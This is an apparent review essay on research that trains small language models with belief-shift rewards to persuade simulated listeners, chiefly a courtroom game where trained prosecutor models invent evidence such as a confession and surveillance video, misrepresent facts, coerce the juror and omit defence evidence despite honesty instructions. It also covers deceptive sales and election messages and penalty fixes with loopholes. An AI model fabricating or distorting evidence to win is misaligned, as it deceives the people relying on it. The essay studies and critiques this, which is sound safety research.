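In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way, once with PPO and once with GRPO. The listener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the persuader's reward was the change in that rating. With either algorithm, training raised the average gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 points to 0.38. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model not trained on this task, had an average gain of 1.27 points.

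PPO training also improved the persuader's results with two listeners not used in training. Its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points against a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 against a Qwen model. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved the Mistral listener further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama one.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) takes this further by probing the listener's belief at every turn, so that training can credit the turns that changed it. It reports that this method beat training on the final outcome alone and carried over to new listener models. Both kinds of reward measure how far a belief moved, so they don't distinguish a good argument from an invented fact.

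### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

To find out what a persuader learns from such a reward, a researcher has to know when it is making things up. That is hard in an open debate, where a model can cite any fact. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using a courtroom game. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had built the game in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

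Each case comes with a summary of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, and the prosecutor may use only the evidence listed. Mentioning a person, object, document, date or number that appears in neither the summary nor the list is fabrication, which a program can count. Distorting a real item is a separate offence, misrepresentation. For example, if an item describes a witness who saw a man of similar build near a shop, claiming that the witness identified the defendant inside the shop would be misrepresentation, and adding a second witness would be fabrication. Drawing an aggressive conclusion from the real item counts as neither.

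Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors, with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the juror. The prosecutor sent three messages, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5, while a stubborn one, instructed to discount weak arguments, started at 0.1. The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers trained the prosecutors with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100.

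The juror's model also checked the prosecutor's messages for 42 persuasion strategies, of which Wei and colleagues class 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Some misaligned strategies distort the facts, for example by fabricating or misrepresenting them or by passing off rumour as evidence. Others are coercive, such as making threats, misstating the burden of proof or dictating what the juror should believe.

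### More convictions, more invented evidence

Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror started at a 0.1 probability of guilt, so the largest possible shift was 0.9, and the trained prosecutors raised the probability to 0.96 on average. With an average that high, the strength of the real evidence could have had little effect on the juror's final belief.

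Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although the prosecutor's prompt required honesty about what it presented. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 per cent. Training against a listener who was harder to persuade made fabrication more common. The 4-billion-parameter model fabricated something in 73 per cent of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror.

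In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model, acting as prosecutor, first cited real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror's probability of guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.45. The juror's explanation cited the lack of a confession or an eyewitness to the theft. In the next round, the model in effect used that explanation as a guide to what to invent, and produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list of evidence, and the records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

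Both models also made more false claims than before training in two games that were not part of the training, one about selling a house and one about nutrition advice. The larger model's count more than doubled.

### Which arguments moved the juror

Wei and colleagues also examined 8,800 games to see which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts. Some cases are easy to win and some prompts produce better prosecutors, which would distort a simple correlation. To adjust for this, they subtracted the typical effect of the case, and of the prompt and model, from each final belief, and did the same for each strategy's use. For example, if a case normally ends at a probability of 0.6 and one game ends at 0.7, that game counts as 0.1 above expectation.

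Misrepresentation, fabrication and dictating the juror's belief had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training increased them most. But several honest strategies, including logical appeal, also had positive correlations, so a prosecutor could have earned more reward by arguing better from real evidence. The reward did not favor honest strategies over dishonest ones, and Wei and colleagues suggest that training settled on whichever were easiest to discover.

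The correlations don't prove that each strategy caused the shift. A prosecutor that is already winning may be more likely to announce that guilt is now over 90 per cent, in which case the juror's high belief came first. This objection is weaker for fabrication, because the prosecutor in the theft case invented evidence while the juror was still unconvinced.

### Lies and unrecognised inventions

A model may make a claim despite recognising that it has no support, or it may fail to recognise that it invented the claim. To distinguish deception from the second case, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100 of training. They then asked the model at each of these steps whether each claim was true of the case. One version of the question included only the case and the evidence. The other came mid-trial, with an instruction to answer truthfully for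 the court record.

The fabrications became more blatant during training, since later claims were easier to recognise as false. But the longer the models trained, the more claims they accepted as true from any fixed set. They also made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is deception and some comes from failing to recognise false claims, a problem that training makes worse.

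In the trial version of the question, a model that defends its claim in front of the judge may have failed to recognise that it invented the claim, or it may still be playing the prosecutor. The test can't fully separate these explanations. The auditor may also have wrongly counted some of the claims as fabrications. For example, the paper illustrates the test with the claim that no one reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, but the auditor's instructions exclude claims about missing evidence from the count of fabrications.

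### Instructions, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues first tried a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6 per cent for the smaller model and 14 per cent for the larger. They then added demonstrations by fine-tuning the models on 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The reductions for the smaller and larger models were 19 and 27 per cent when the demonstrations came from the model itself, and 45 and 16 per cent when they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

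Most of this disappeared within 100 steps of training on belief shift, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one game, the prosecutor listed the prohibited strategies in its reasoning and said it would avoid false claims. It then cited a date and a history of verification for a letter, though neither was in the evidence.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found, and trained for 200 steps. With the stubborn juror, the penalty for three such strategies cancels the largest possible belief shift.

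| Training with the penalty | Change in misaligned strategies per game, 4B and 8B | Change in belief shift, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | −57% and −55% | +27% and +26% |
| After demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% and −61% | +31% and +49% |

The penalty made the models less persuasive. Without it, and with the ordinary prompt, training increased the belief shift by 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger. The demonstrations restored some of the lost persuasiveness, probably because they gave the model honest arguments to build on. With both the demonstrations and the penalty, the small models were comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in their combination of persuasion and misaligned strategies.

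The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One possible reason is that it counts strategies instead of individual claims, so the prosecutor loses the same 0.3 whether it fabricates one claim in a game or six. Once it has invented a confession, it can invent a video with no further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove this loophole, but Wei and colleagues didn't report testing that.

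To test whether models would fabricate less if they got better at recognising fabrications, an extra training objective taught them to tell real evidence from invented evidence. Their accuracy became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed, because using them still earned more reward. Conversely, models trained with the penalty used fewer misaligned strategies without becoming noticeably better at spotting fabrications. Failure to recognise fabrications is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the problem, even if it accounts for some of the false claims.

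Avoiding the 11 strategies is also a low standard of honesty. After demonstrations and penalty training, the 4-billion-parameter model argued the theft case again from real evidence, and the juror's probability of guilt reached 0.82 after two rounds. In those rounds, the prosecutor left out testimony that one defendant's wife had carried the bag into the front room herself. Omitting evidence that helps the defence isn't listed as a misaligned strategy, and time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear are classed as aligned.

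### Penalising false beliefs instead of phrases

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes belief misalignment, a measure that can detect misleading omissions. It is the distance between what the listener believes and what is true. Suppose a house has no garage, but a seller's vague praise of its convenience raises a buyer's estimate of the chance of a garage from 0.5 to 0.9. Belief misalignment also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even if everything the seller said was literally true. An older measure, which Abdulhai and colleagues call deceptive regret, records only how much the belief changed, so correcting a buyer's mistake would score as badly as causing one.

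Models given ordinary goals behaved deceptively in about 26 per cent of turns across four kinds of dialogue. Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward that discouraged deception, and reported 77.6 per cent less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Because the comparison is with other models, it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. The method also requires a known truth for each belief, which is easy to supply for a house with five listed features. But an Old Bailey record contains only the evidence and the verdict, and for an opinion about immigration policy, there may be no correct belief to measure against.

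### Competing for customers, voters and readers

The courtroom results fit earlier work on other rewards. Wei and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues (2025) of models optimised for user feedback as evidence that such training can increase deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities.

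For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages and the audience chose between them. One method, a kind of filtered fine-tuning, trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. A second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's written reactions. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The table shows results for text feedback, with the win rate measured against the untrained model.

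| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in most of the tests, but winning didn't always depend on it. The Llama model won more readers on social media with less disinformation, and the Qwen model misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing.

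The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The election figures also combine two runs, and only the social media figures come from a single run. "Sales" means how often simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch, and the 14 per cent is a relative increase from a low starting level.

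El and Zou also tested one result on people, asking which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The Llama sales model wrote one before training with text feedback and the other after. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as the simulated customers' 55.9 per cent. For this task, the improvement with simulated customers carried over to people. The test doesn't show that deception caused the improvement, since the checker found misrepresentation in fewer than 3 per cent of the trained model's pitches.

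### From a simulated juror to people

Choosing between two product descriptions is very different from believing an invented confession. The prompt for Wei and colleagues' juror said that the evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so a written confession should move even a stubborn juror close to certainty.

A person who knew the prosecutor's habits would give a confession less weight. Suppose that 20 per cent of guilty defendants and no innocent ones have left a real confession, and that the prosecutor invents a confession in half of the cases where none exists. The juror then sees a confession in 60 per cent of guilty cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 50 per cent of innocent ones. Seeing one multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2, which raises a probability of 0.10 to about 0.12. The simulated juror's instructions stayed the same throughout training, so it never learned to distrust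 the prosecutor, and fabrication remained effective.

Model listeners can also abandon correct answers under pressure alone. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested this on exam questions with known answers. Three turns of misleading argument reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 56 to 27 per cent, so it lost about half of its correct answers. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) name the same weakness in the title of *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*. However, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

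*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with people. It uses 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, in which the original poster had credited one reply in each pair with changing their view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their Cohen's kappa scores were between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

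People responded better to replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive words such as "certainly" helped with people but had no reliable effect on the models, which is some evidence against the suspicion that models are simply swayed by forceful language. But the trained prosecutors used a more specific kind of pressure, such as stating that the probability of guilt was now 98 per cent. This gives the simulated juror the number it has to write down next, which a human juror doesn't have to do.

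Wei and colleagues repeated their comparison of repairs using a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar trade-offs, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's quirks. The similarity is weaker evidence about people, because Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Better simulated jurors are possible. Cheng and colleagues gave models explicit rules for changing their minds, including one with two adjustable exponents:

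new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. When α and β both equal 1, a juror follows Bayes' rule. Such a juror who starts with a 0.10 probability of guilt moves to 0.50 after seeing evidence with a strength of 9. A juror who underreacts, with β = 0.5, moves only to 0.25, and one who overreacts, with β = 2, moves to 0.90. Persuaders trained against a mixture of these jurors changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than persuaders trained only against jurors who followed Bayes' rule.

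Cheng and colleagues also fitted the exponents to real Old Bailey verdicts. For the stronger models, the fitted rules matched the verdicts about 5 to 9 per cent better than the model did when asked to play a judge with a described personality. A simulated juror that matches past verdicts on real evidence could still accept invented evidence too readily.

The model that audited the strategies also played the juror and supplied the penalty, so a blind spot in it could affect all three. Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with the auditor 95 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. The students saw the verdicts before judging, which may have raised agreement. The games also came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty for 100 steps, so the review did not cover the prosecutors trained on belief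 shift alone, whose sixfold increase in fabrication is the main result.

Still, anyone can check the published games against the list and find details those prosecutors invented, including the surveillance video. The prosecutors were small models, but a 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

These results don't show that the trained prosecutors would persuade a real jury. In the 2025 experiments with people, telling a model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive. But training made the prosecutors fabricate more, whether or not fabrication would persuade people. They were rewarded for shifting the beliefs of a listener that couldn't check their claims, and they learned to invent evidence in almost every game despite instructions to be honest. If a developer released a persuader trained this way,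 people would receive false claims even if they didn't believe them.
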